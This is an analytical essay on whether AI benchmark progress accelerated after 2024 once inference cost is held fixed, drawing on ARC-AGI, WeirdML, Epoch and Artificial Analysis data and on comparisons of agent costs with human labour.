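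Reasoning may help less on visual tasks because thinking longer doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short questions about images that people find easy, covering skills such as reading text and following objects, and models still have consistent weaknesses on them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by cause. It attributed 53% to errors in seeing the image, 41% to errors in inferring things not directly visible, and only 5% to errors in abstract reasoning.

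Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. If one model's repeated attempts are this similar, a majority vote would often return the same error.

*Lost in Perception* (2026) tested the role of misreading more directly, using physics and geometry problems with diagrams. Models given a verified description of the diagram solved many of the problems they had previously failed. They still failed others, which suggests that reasoning was the obstacle there. The test covered only five models and none of the leading closed ones.

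None of these three studies establishes how scores change with the length of thinking. Reasoning models do score higher on some visual tests. Epoch AI found that they did notably better on VPCT, which also requires a model to interpret images.

### Answers without written reasoning

The strictest comparison at equal tokens makes the model answer immediately, with no written reasoning, so it can't gain by writing more. On a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 gets 45% right without reasoning and about 91% with up to 12,000 tokens of it. When the prompt repeats the problem five times, the model can answer immediately and still solve about half of the problems estimated to take a typical AIME qualifier three to four minutes.

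Repetition helps because the model does some computation for every token it reads. Meaningless filler also helps, and Opus 4.5's score rises from 45% to 51% when the prompt includes the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer. Language models from before 2024 couldn't use filler without special training, and the first to benefit measurably from repetition or filler was Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. A strict comparison therefore has to fix the length of both the prompt and the answer.

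Denain reports that what models can do in a single forward pass seems to be growing exponentially. He adds that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be driving this growth and that it may require larger models. This is good evidence that models are improving at a fixed number of tokens, but it doesn't show a speed-up. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it is a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale, and Denain gives no separate rates for the years before and after 2024.

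The trend for non-reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index is a less strict version of the same comparison, because the length of their output was not limited. Their scores rose by 6 points a year, no faster than the record score rose before April 2024. However, the data stop in early 2025, just when they would have become most useful.

The speed-up may therefore depend on how many tokens the comparison allows. Scores without written reasoning have improved, but so far show no sign of acceleration. At several thousand tokens per question, reasoning models scored much higher on hard mathematics than older models that spent the same tokens on repeated attempts. Most of these experiments compare models from a single generation, so they don't show whether progress at that token budget also became faster afterwards.

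### Why equal tokens can have unequal costs

OpenAI published a chart that plots the accuracy of its open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b against the number of tokens they write, at three levels of effort. The chart doesn't account for the larger model's extra computation per token, but the models differ less in computation than in total parameter count, because each uses only part of its parameters for any one token.

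A model that uses all its parameters performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs about 510 trillion operations to write 8,000 tokens. A model with 7 billion could write about 36,600 tokens with the same computation, enough for four attempts of 8,000 tokens, but a comparison at equal tokens would allow it only one.

Even for a single model, the cost of a given number of output tokens depends on how many attempts they are split across. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token question with one 16,000-token answer costs 16.1 cents. Sixteen attempts of 1,000 tokens each cost 17.6 cents, because the provider charges full price for the question each time unless it discounts repeated input.

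The short attempts may cost the provider less than one long chain with the same total number of tokens. A standard model refers back to all the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one, so one chain of 16,000 tokens requires about 128 million such references. Sixteen chains of 1,000 tokens require about 8 million, not counting references to the question. The short attempts can also run at the same time, so the user gets an answer sooner.

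## Whether the change of pace appears at a fixed price

Most cost-adjusted studies do not estimate the rate of progress before the 2024 break, so the later rate has no baseline. Gundlach and colleagues had good price data only from April 2024 onward, and they note that this leaves out any price changes in the technology's first years.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) tracks prices over a longer period than coding scores. Its SWE-bench Verified series begins in October 2024, a month after the first reasoning models came out. The odds of solving an issue grew about 5.8-fold a year from then on, but the series has no earlier rate to compare this with. The price series runs from GPT-3 in 2020, at $60 per million input tokens, to GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, at $1, so the price roughly halved each year. But Luna is a far better model than GPT-3 and reasons before it answers, so this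 series holds neither the score nor the cost of a task constant.

### Data from before the break

An older table of token prices from Epoch AI starts in November 2021, when GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens and scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. By March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68% at $2 per million tokens. The price of matching GPT-3's score had fallen at least 30-fold in under 16 months, or about 14-fold a year. Neither model wrote a long chain of thought by default, so the price per token is a reasonable proxy for the cost of an answer.

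That early rate is close to the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye measured on five benchmarks over the past three years. They also report coarser evidence that prices have fallen at about this rate since November 2021.

A constant rate of price decline counts against a speed-up at a fixed price. In the break-even formula, the price of a given score falls by a factor of 10^(f/b) each year, where f is the number of points gained per year at a fixed cost and b is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in cost. If the rate of price decline and b both stayed the same, f did too.

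But b may have risen, because reasoning models gave buyers a new way to turn money into higher scores. If b went from 5 to 8 while prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the fixed-cost trend would have risen from about 5.6 to 8.9 points a year. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so a fair comparison of the two periods would have to use scores of similar age. They have published their data and code, so someone could attempt this, though the three years of data include only about one year before the first reasoning models.

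Cheap models offer another rough check, and their progress sped up little or not at all, while the pace of the record score nearly doubled. In the September scores from Epoch AI, OpenAI's budget model improved from 113 points (GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023) to 127 (GPT-4o mini, July 2024), or about 13 points a year. It then reached 156 with GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, or about 15 points a year. Anthropic's small Haiku models gained about 16 points a year both from March to October 2024 and over the following year.

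Luna's answers probably cost more than GPT-4o mini's because it reasons first, so the later rate at a truly fixed cost would be lower than 15 points a year. But the earlier rate is very uncertain because the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score is more than 12 points wide. That alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 20 points a year. This small sample suggests that affordable models were already improving fast before 2024, but it can't rule out a speed-up.

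### Putting measured values into the formula

The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, a difference of 7.2. If the cost of running record-setting models was flat before the break and then grew 3- to 18-fold a year, the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, cost growth rose from zero to between 0.48 and 1.26 powers of ten a year. The whole speed-up then disappears if b, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in cost, is about 15 with costs tripling each year (7.2 / 0.48) or about 6 with costs growing 18-fold (7.2 / 1.26).

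The next table shows the fixed-cost trend after the break for several values of b. The trend before the break is 8.3 points a year in every case.

| Points per tenfold increase in cost (b) | Costs triple each year | Costs grow 18-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 2.9 |

One way to estimate b is to look at a single model at several effort settings. An older version of the index from Epoch AI scored each setting separately:

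| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on (token limit) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136.2 | 139.2 (64,000) | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 138.4 | 139.9 (16,000) | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 136.3 | 140.2 (32,000) | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.6 | 140.6 (27,000) | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 | 142.5 (32,000) | 4.4 |

The table doesn't include costs, so calculating b from these gains requires guessing how much longer the answers became. Thinking lengthened the small Qwen model's answers 4.5-fold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought on hard mathematics were up to thirty times as long as its predecessor's answers. The gains imply a b of about 2 to 7 if cost rose 4.5-fold, and 1 to 3 if it rose thirtyfold.

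The last increases in effort raised scores even less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 2.1 points when it could think for up to 16,000 tokens, and only another 0.9 when the limit quadrupled. Across eight OpenAI models, going from medium to high effort added 0.8 points on average, and three scored slightly lower. GPT-5 was one of the three, and AIgazine reports that a bug had made Epoch run the model's high setting as medium. After the correction, the two settings had the same overall score.

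All these gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. The 90% interval for a single model of this period is typically 3 or 4 points wide, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score differs by 2.6 points between the older table and the September one. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates, which should make such comparisons more reliable.

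The effort settings alone suggest that most of the speed-up remains at a fixed price, unless costs grew near the top of the range. But they measure only the gain from longer answers, and record-setting models also became more expensive because they were larger. Paying for a larger model seems to raise scores more than paying for longer answers. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, five times as much as Luna did at its launch eleven weeks later, and scored 2.5 points higher on the index. Luna's score included eleven more weeks of progress, worth somewhere between 1.3 and 3 points. Without that progress, the gap would have been about 4 to 5 points for a fivefold difference in price, which makes b roughly 5 to 8. This estimate comes from a single pair of models and assumes that they use similar numbers of tokens.

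The fall in prices also suggests a larger b. If the price of a fixed score falls 13-fold a year, the fixed-cost trend f must be about 1.1 times b. The record's rise of 15.5 points a year is the sum of f and the points bought with higher spending, so b is about 10 if record-setting costs triple each year and about 6.5 if they grow 18-fold. After the break, f is then about 11 points a year in the first case and 7 in the second. The trend before the break was 8.3 points a year, so about a third of the speed-up remains at fixed cost in the first case and none in the second.

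This estimate probably deserves more weight than the one from effort settings, because a small b implies price falls that nobody has observed. However, Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, while the index includes many other tests, so b could differ between the two. The record's slopes are also uncertain. Epoch AI advises caution with index scores from before 2023, and the 8.3 figure depends partly on those scores.

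Five of the 13 reasoning models that set a record were OpenAI's Pro versions, the most expensive models, which use extra computation on each answer. Replacing them with the standard versions slows the record's rise only slightly, from 14 points a year to about 13. The extra spending on Pro models therefore explains little of the steeper slope, although standard models may have become more expensive as well.

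### If costs were already changing before 2024

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that costs were flat before the break. If the cost of setting a record was already tripling every year, the whole speed-up remains at the low end of the 3- to 18-fold range for cost growth after the break. At the high end, b would have to be about 9 for the speed-up to disappear.

Costs might equally have been falling. GPT-3.5 Turbo was better than GPT-3 and thirty times cheaper per token than GPT-3 was in 2021, so scores could rise in those years without higher prices. GPT-4 then came out at a higher price, and a trend drawn through so few releases depends heavily on where it starts. If costs were falling threefold a year before the break, the change in cost growth was larger, and a b of only 4 to 8 would remove the speed-up. That range includes the estimate from GPT-5.5 and Luna.

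### WeirdML, where the pace did not change

In its April report, Epoch AI found no speed-up on one of its four metrics, the index based on Håvard Tveit Ihle's *WeirdML*. In this benchmark, models write machine-learning programs for 17 unusual tasks. In one task, the program must identify which of five shapes is hidden among 512 points, some of them noise. In another, it must learn to recognise digits from 26 labelled examples and a large unlabelled set.

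A model submits a program, receives its accuracy and output, and can revise it, for a total of five submissions, of which the best counts. Each program must finish within two minutes on one older graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The model has no outside tools. Ihle averages the results over several runs of each task.

A single straight line predicted the scores best. Ihle also converted the scores into time horizons like METR's, and a single exponential fits those well too. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). The human times behind these horizons are estimates from four language models, which Ihle asked how long a median AI researcher would take to reach each of five accuracy levels. No one was timed on the tasks, and the models' estimates sometimes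 differed more than tenfold.

Ihle also estimated the times for three tasks without seeing the models' answers, and these estimates were 3 to 8 times lower. Adjusting all the times to match lowers the horizons by a similar factor but changes the doubling time only to 5.7 months, so the doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. METR's horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and WeirdML's about every 146 days, so the lack of a speed-up doesn't mean progress is slow.

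WeirdML, however, does not fix inference cost. Its limits apply to the submitted program and the number of submissions, while the cost of running the model varies widely. Ihle left out o1-pro because it was too expensive to run. Even though models could use more compute for reasoning, their record scores showed no change of pace.

Ihle also tracked the cheapest model that reaches each accuracy level, in steps of five percentage points up to 55%. The cost of reaching a given level halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a 65-fold fall each year. Other ways of fitting the line give halving times from 1.7 to 2.4 months, or yearly falls from roughly 146-fold to 33-fold. GPT-4 cost $0.60 per task, while Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from December 2024, matched its score for $0.0014 per task.

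This is much faster than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold average, probably in part because most of the scores were less than two years old. Ihle also applied mid-2025 prices to every model, which may understate what open models cost at release. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with about a year of history, the halving time was between 1.0 and 2.4 months.

The WeirdML cost data come closest to a public before-and-after test. The benchmark's website has a downloadable table of results and plots the cost-score frontier every six months from July 2023 to July 2025, so the data fall on both sides of the break. But Ihle fits a single rate to the whole period, and there are few early models for estimating a separate rate before the break. Most models from before mid-2023 can't read enough text at once to attempt the tasks.

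### Why WeirdML might differ

Epoch AI's April report offers three possible explanations. The first is that WeirdML tightly limits submissions, computing and tools. If the speed-up elsewhere came from agents that can work for hours and correct themselves many times, they have little chance to do so on WeirdML. AISI's cybersecurity tests fit this explanation, since their trend is steeper at larger token budgets. Running old and new models on WeirdML with fifty submissions instead of five would test the explanation directly.

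Developers may also have trained their models mainly for other kinds of task. Epoch notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of setup, and Ihle keeps the details of most WeirdML tasks private. Reinforcement learning suits tasks like these, because a program can mark every answer. If this explanation is right, the speed-up on mathematics and ordinary programming has not spread even to closely related work.

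Weak statistical power is the simplest explanation, and the data can't exclude it. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. If its horizon had doubled every seven months until September 2024, as METR's did over the longer run, it would have doubled about 2.1 times in the 15 months after GPT-4's first result, compared with 3.1 times at the rate Ihle measured. Ihle has only a couple of record-setting models from that period to detect a difference of one doubling.

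Epoch's forecasting test was also less demanding for WeirdML. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the first curves used data up to June 2024 and were used to predict the months in which reasoning models arrived. On WeirdML, the first curves used data up to January 2025, which already included several of those models. The late start can't be the whole reason the test found no speed-up on WeirdML, because the mathematics index also started late, in September 2024, and still showed one. A change of pace as large as the one on the mathematics index might have been visible on WeirdML, but a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed.

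## Leaderboards that plot score against cost

WeirdML's website plots each model's score against the cost of running it. The ARC Prize Foundation, Artificial Analysis and a group at Princeton publish similar charts that include newer models. The models with the best score for their cost form the cost-score frontier, which Gundlach and colleagues used for their GPQA Diamond trends. The direction the frontier moves is a clue to how much progress came from spending more.

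### Building and reading the frontier

The frontier consists of every model that scores higher than all cheaper models. The other models are dominated, which means a buyer could get at least the same score for less money. In this invented example, three models come out in January and two more in December.

| Model | Released | Cost per task | Score | On the January frontier | On the December frontier |
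|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | $0.10 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| B | January | $1 | 50 | Yes | No, D costs less |
| C | January | $2 | 45 | No, B is better and cheaper | No |
| D | December | $0.20 | 50 | | Yes |
| E | December | $10 | 65 | | Yes |

Model D shifts the frontier to the left because the price of 50 points falls from $1 to 20 cents. For a buyer with 20 cents per task, this is also an upward shift, from A's 30 points to 50. A buyer with $1 per task gets no higher score, since the best available is 50 on both dates. Model E extends the frontier to the right by raising the record from 50 to 65, at ten times the price of B.

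Spending more can't by itself produce an upward or leftward shift, because an upward shift compares scores at equal cost and a leftward shift compares costs at equal score. An extension to the right can come from spending alone. Suppose someone had run model B in January at a much higher effort setting, for $10 per task, and scored 59. Then 9 of E's 15 extra points were already available by spending more on B, and only 6 came from a better model. If B would have stayed at 50 no matter how much anyone spent, all 15 came from a better model. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the chart unless someone has run the older model at the higher cost.

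The highest-scoring model is always on the frontier, however expensive it is, so being at the frontier's high-cost end is not a sign of good value.

### ARC-AGI-1, from thousands of dollars to two cents

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, began requiring cost figures alongside scores after it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs on the same 100 puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times the computation. The extra 12 points came almost entirely from higher spending, which extends the frontier to the right, at roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase.

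The estimated cost of the larger run has changed several times since, though its token count has stayed at 5.7 billion. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price. The first estimate, which Ord used, was about $3,000 per puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which raised the estimate to about $30,000 (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next version of the test, gives $20,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize adopted the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, and the estimate fell to $4,560. The estimate for the smaller run is now $26.

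ARC Prize seems not to have updated one row of its table in the last revision. For the smaller run on 400 public puzzles, the table lists a total of $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives the original total as $6,677. At $80 per million tokens, the total would be about $8,900.

Nobody outside OpenAI could use the preview to get these scores at any of these prices. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, and it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder.

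By December 2025 GPT-5.2 had matched the preview's higher score for about $12 per puzzle, mostly because it ran far fewer attempts in parallel. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a small Chinese model reached 89.0% for 2 cents per puzzle in July 2026. Over 19 months, the price per puzzle fell about 228,000-fold from the $4,560 run, or about 1,300-fold from the $26 run, which scored 13 points lower than the new model. I trust the second figure more, because the first mainly reflects how little the extra thousand samples had improved the score.

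The frontier for ARC-AGI-1 therefore moved mostly to the left between December 2024 and July 2026. It also moved up at low budgets, where the test has a rare baseline from before the first reasoning models. Scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. GPT-4o wrote short answers, so a puzzle probably cost cents. Two years later, a few cents per puzzle was enough to score 89%. ARC Prize also argued that no amount of extra computation would have raised GPT-4 to o3's scores. If that is right, most of the jump from 5% to 75.7% required a better model.

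This is a clear speed-up at a roughly fixed price, but developers had begun to train for the test. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. Special-purpose programs had also long scored far higher than language models. Brute-force search could reach up to 50% years earlier, and by late 2024 a large combination of cheap contest entries scored 81% on a private set. If the frontier includes those programs, the later gain at low cost is much smaller.

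### ARC-AGI-2, where the frontier moved up

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder puzzles, each of which at least two people from the general public solved in testing. The released o3 scored below 3%. Later results were much better and cost little:

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max effort | 61.4% | $0.04 |
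| December 2026 | Winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% | No more than about $0.42 |

The 2025 result comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, and the 2026 result comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The last cost is an upper limit based on the computing budget for contest entries, which was $50 for 120 puzzles as of July, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. I assume this limit still applied at the end of the contest.

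In thirteen months the best contest score rose 67 points while costs stayed in the range of cents, so higher spending can explain little of the gain. However, the contest entries are built specifically for these puzzles and were scored on a private set, while DeepSeek's model was scored on a semi-private one, so the three rows aren't strictly comparable.

How much extra effort helps also depends on the test. Going from low to max effort added 5 points to the DeepSeek model's score on ARC-AGI-1, where it already scored 84%, and 15 points on ARC-AGI-2, where it started from 46%.

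### ARC-AGI-3, where more thinking cost less

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no stated rules or goal. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needed on a first try. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July, with GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard agent software, which lets a model carry forward its own notes. Astra did far better with a "provider adapter", which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

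The costs in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are for the whole test rather than for one game (rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard software | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard software | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
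| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Of these eight runs, only the adapter runs at max and high effort are on the frontier. With the standard software, medium effort cost 84% more than max effort and scored 24 points lower. A model that thinks longer before each move finishes in fewer moves, so it makes fewer calls and uses fewer tokens in total. On a long task, the effort setting can therefore be a poor predictor of total cost.

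The frontier moved to higher scores between March and September. It probably also moved to higher costs, because ARC Prize's notes limit the leaderboard to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and all of these runs cost more. ARC Prize has still put Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 chart. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record with the standard software at 81.2%, but Faisal doesn't report what that run cost.

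### Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard

ARC-AGI-3 might be unusual because its score rewards efficiency. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as agents on more ordinary work, using nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or a little under $2 each.

Higher reasoning effort failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons with lower effort on the same model. In those cases, where higher effort also cost more, the lower setting was at least as accurate and cost less. Agents' scores vary from run to run, so some of the 21 may be real gains that the scores didn't show, and some of the other 15 may be luck.

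The comparison covers models that were on sale at about the same time in 2025, so it shows the frontier of score against cost at that time, not how the frontier moved. It gives anyone measuring acceleration a reason not to assume that a more expensive run got a higher score.

### Artificial Analysis and the late-2026 frontier

Artificial Analysis (2026) found a much larger effect from effort than Princeton did when it launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max, which cost ten times as much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 29 points between the same two settings, and GPT-6.1 Sol gained 20. Sol gained only 10 on the previous version, so the harder agent tasks in version 5 account for part of the difference. The choice of settings probably accounts for more, since low and max are the two extremes.

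By mid-November, two new releases had changed both ends of the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, which works out to roughly 94 cents per task.

| Model and effort | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | October | 35 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | October | 55 | $1.27 |
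| GPT-6 Astra, max | October | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | October | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 57 | About $0.94 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | November | 65 | $26.54 |

In three weeks, the cost of scoring 57 points fell almost sevenfold, which is a shift to the left on the plot. The record rose 7 points, but the new record-holder cost 2.6 times as much per task as the old one. If Opus 5.5 had kept gaining points at its average rate between low and max effort, spending 2.6 times as much would have added about 10 points. Gains almost certainly shrink at the top, so that estimate is too high, but higher spending could still explain a good part of the 7-point rise. GPT-6.2 Astra is a cheaper improvement, scoring about 62 with a list price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's.

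September's releases moved the score-cost frontier mostly toward lower cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.99 and scored 5 points lower. Every effort setting of GPT-6.1 Sol was on the frontier.

GPT-6 Astra's launch that month was less of an advance. Its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a separate index of coding agents, it used about a third as many tokens and scored 2 points higher, a small gain at about the same total cost. On the main index, it matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 61 at a higher cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 had also scored 61 in August, at $0.84 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Astra cost $1.67 per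 task, so both models achieved the same score for less.

From August to November, mid-range scores became cheaper to reach, and the top score rose but at a higher cost. Those few months can't show whether progress among affordable models has sped up since 2024.

These figures also can't be compared directly with older ones, because the firm keeps replacing its tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives the $1.67 figure for version 4.1.1 of the index. Later in September the same model cost $3.26 per task on a newer version, and on version 5 it cost $6.24, although its list price had not changed. Someone who read the three figures as a trend would conclude that costs had nearly quadrupled in two months. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which puts models from different dates on one continuous scale.

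### Choices that move the points

The way a leaderboard prices input can affect a model's reported cost more than anything about the model itself. Agents send the same growing history back to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for input they have already stored. By Artificial Analysis' count, Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens in its run of the index, about a hundred times as many as it generated. That input would cost about $226,000 at the full list price of $8 per million tokens, or about $4,500 at the 98% discount for stored input. Output adds $11,000, so the total could be from about $16,000 to $237,000, depending on how much of the input came from storage. An older model run before such discounts existed looks expensive partly because all its input was charged at full price.

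A lower price for stored input doesn't always make a model cheaper to run. Anthropic cut that price by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1, but the model still cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol produced 10–30% more output than GPT-6 Sol but cost 31% less, partly because of a larger discount on stored input. It would therefore look slightly less efficient than its predecessor in a comparison at equal tokens, but much more efficient in dollars. The leading models also differ between the two kinds of chart. In November, Meta was on Artificial Analysis' cost frontier but not on its frontier for output tokens, where Fable 5.2 was the only model not made by OpenAI.

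List prices are only a proxy for what buyers pay or what a run costs the provider. The o3 preview is the extreme case, with cost estimates for the same set of tokens that differ by a factor of ten.

A leaderboard also needs a rule for counting the cost of retries. Suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time. A user who can recognise success and retries until the agent succeeds pays $4 on average for each finished task, but a leaderboard that counted only the successful attempt would report $1. Zeng and colleagues ran one model on every ARC-AGI-3 public game, reran the games that scored below 80 with a second model, and kept the higher score for each. The full cost of that method includes the runs they discarded.

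Agent software can raise a model's score and lower its cost at the same time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations, with no change to the model. Zeng and colleagues report that the same model scored 95.35% on the public games with their own software, against a verified score of 13.33%. Another outside team's agent finished all of those games for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Teams can study the public games in advance, so neither result is directly comparable with Astra's. But if a chart shows new models running on new software and old models on old software, the software's contribution will look like progress in the models. A fair test of acceleration would rerun the old models with the new software.

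The same goes for effort settings. At low effort, Opus 5.5 cost slightly more than GPT-6.2 Sol and scored 22 points less, so a buyer with a dollar per task would do better with the cheaper model at a high setting. A leaderboard that tests every model only at max effort would leave out many of the low-cost results that show what a small budget can buy. If its older entries used lower settings, part of the apparent rise in the top score would come from the change in settings.

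## What agents cost compared with human workers

An agent's cost per task is hard to judge without knowing what a person would charge for the same task. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, which would be cheap if the task took an engineer a day but expensive if it took ten minutes. METR's data allow a more direct comparison because they include how long each task takes a person. Using these data, Toby Ord found signs that agents were becoming more expensive relative to people, but a later analysis found that agents cost about 3% as much as people, with no upward trend.

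### Ord's hourly rates

Ord asked METR how much it had spent testing each model. METR replied that the totals would be misleading because it runs agents until their scores stop improving, and sometimes much longer. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, which shows the time horizon each model reaches at each level of spending per task. Both axes are logarithmic. The line for human engineers, at about $120 an hour, is nearly straight, while the models' curves rise and then flatten.

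Ord read two points off each curve. At the "sweet spot", the model's cost per hour of human work is lowest. At the "saturation point", the horizon has almost stopped growing, which he defined as needing 10% more spending to lengthen it by 1%. At any point on the curve,

hourly cost = budget per task / time horizon at that budget

The budgets in this table come from multiplying his hourly costs by the horizons:

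| Worker | Time horizon | Hourly cost | Budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | About $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours (its limit) | $350 | $525 |
| Human engineer | Any | $120 | $120 per hour of work |

GPT-5's time horizon grew less than threefold while its budget grew about 25-fold. Grok 4 was far cheaper, but its hourly cost also rose, from 40 cents at its most cost-effective point to $13 where its time horizon began to level off.

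Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that METR's trend came partly from unsustainable growth in inference spending. If so, the practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's record.

Ord compared hourly costs with horizons rather than release dates, so the rise in hourly costs over time is an inference from newer models' tendency to have longer horizons. The prices were also doubtful, because METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart that used tokens instead of dollars showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others, which supports his suspicion. By February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he was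 calling his result only weak evidence of a noisy trend.

### A cost ratio of about 3%

A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. A more detailed 2026 analysis from Redwood uses METR's records of individual runs. For each model, it selects the tasks the model completed that take a person between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's horizon, or roughly 1 hour 35 minutes to 2 hours 35 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon. It then divides the inference cost of each successful run by what a person would have earned for the task.

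For recent frontier models, the median ratio of agent cost to human cost is about 3%, and it did not rise as the models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours. If a human costs $120 an hour, an agent at that ratio costs $3.60 for an hour-long task and about $29 for an eight-hour one. The trend is the same with a wider or narrower range of task lengths. It also holds at each model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive there.

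Counting failed runs barely changes the ratio of agent cost to human pay for most models, but raises it for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive. All three are early OpenAI reasoning models, so the move to reasoning may have raised costs relative to human pay until later models brought them back down.

### Why the two methods disagree about GPT-5

In the Redwood analysis, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. By Ord's method, however, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours.

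The gap arises because METR fits one curve to tasks of every length. A success on an eight-hour task shifts the whole curve towards longer tasks, which raises the horizon, the point where the curve crosses 50%. Once the budget passed $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method therefore divides the price of roughly a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

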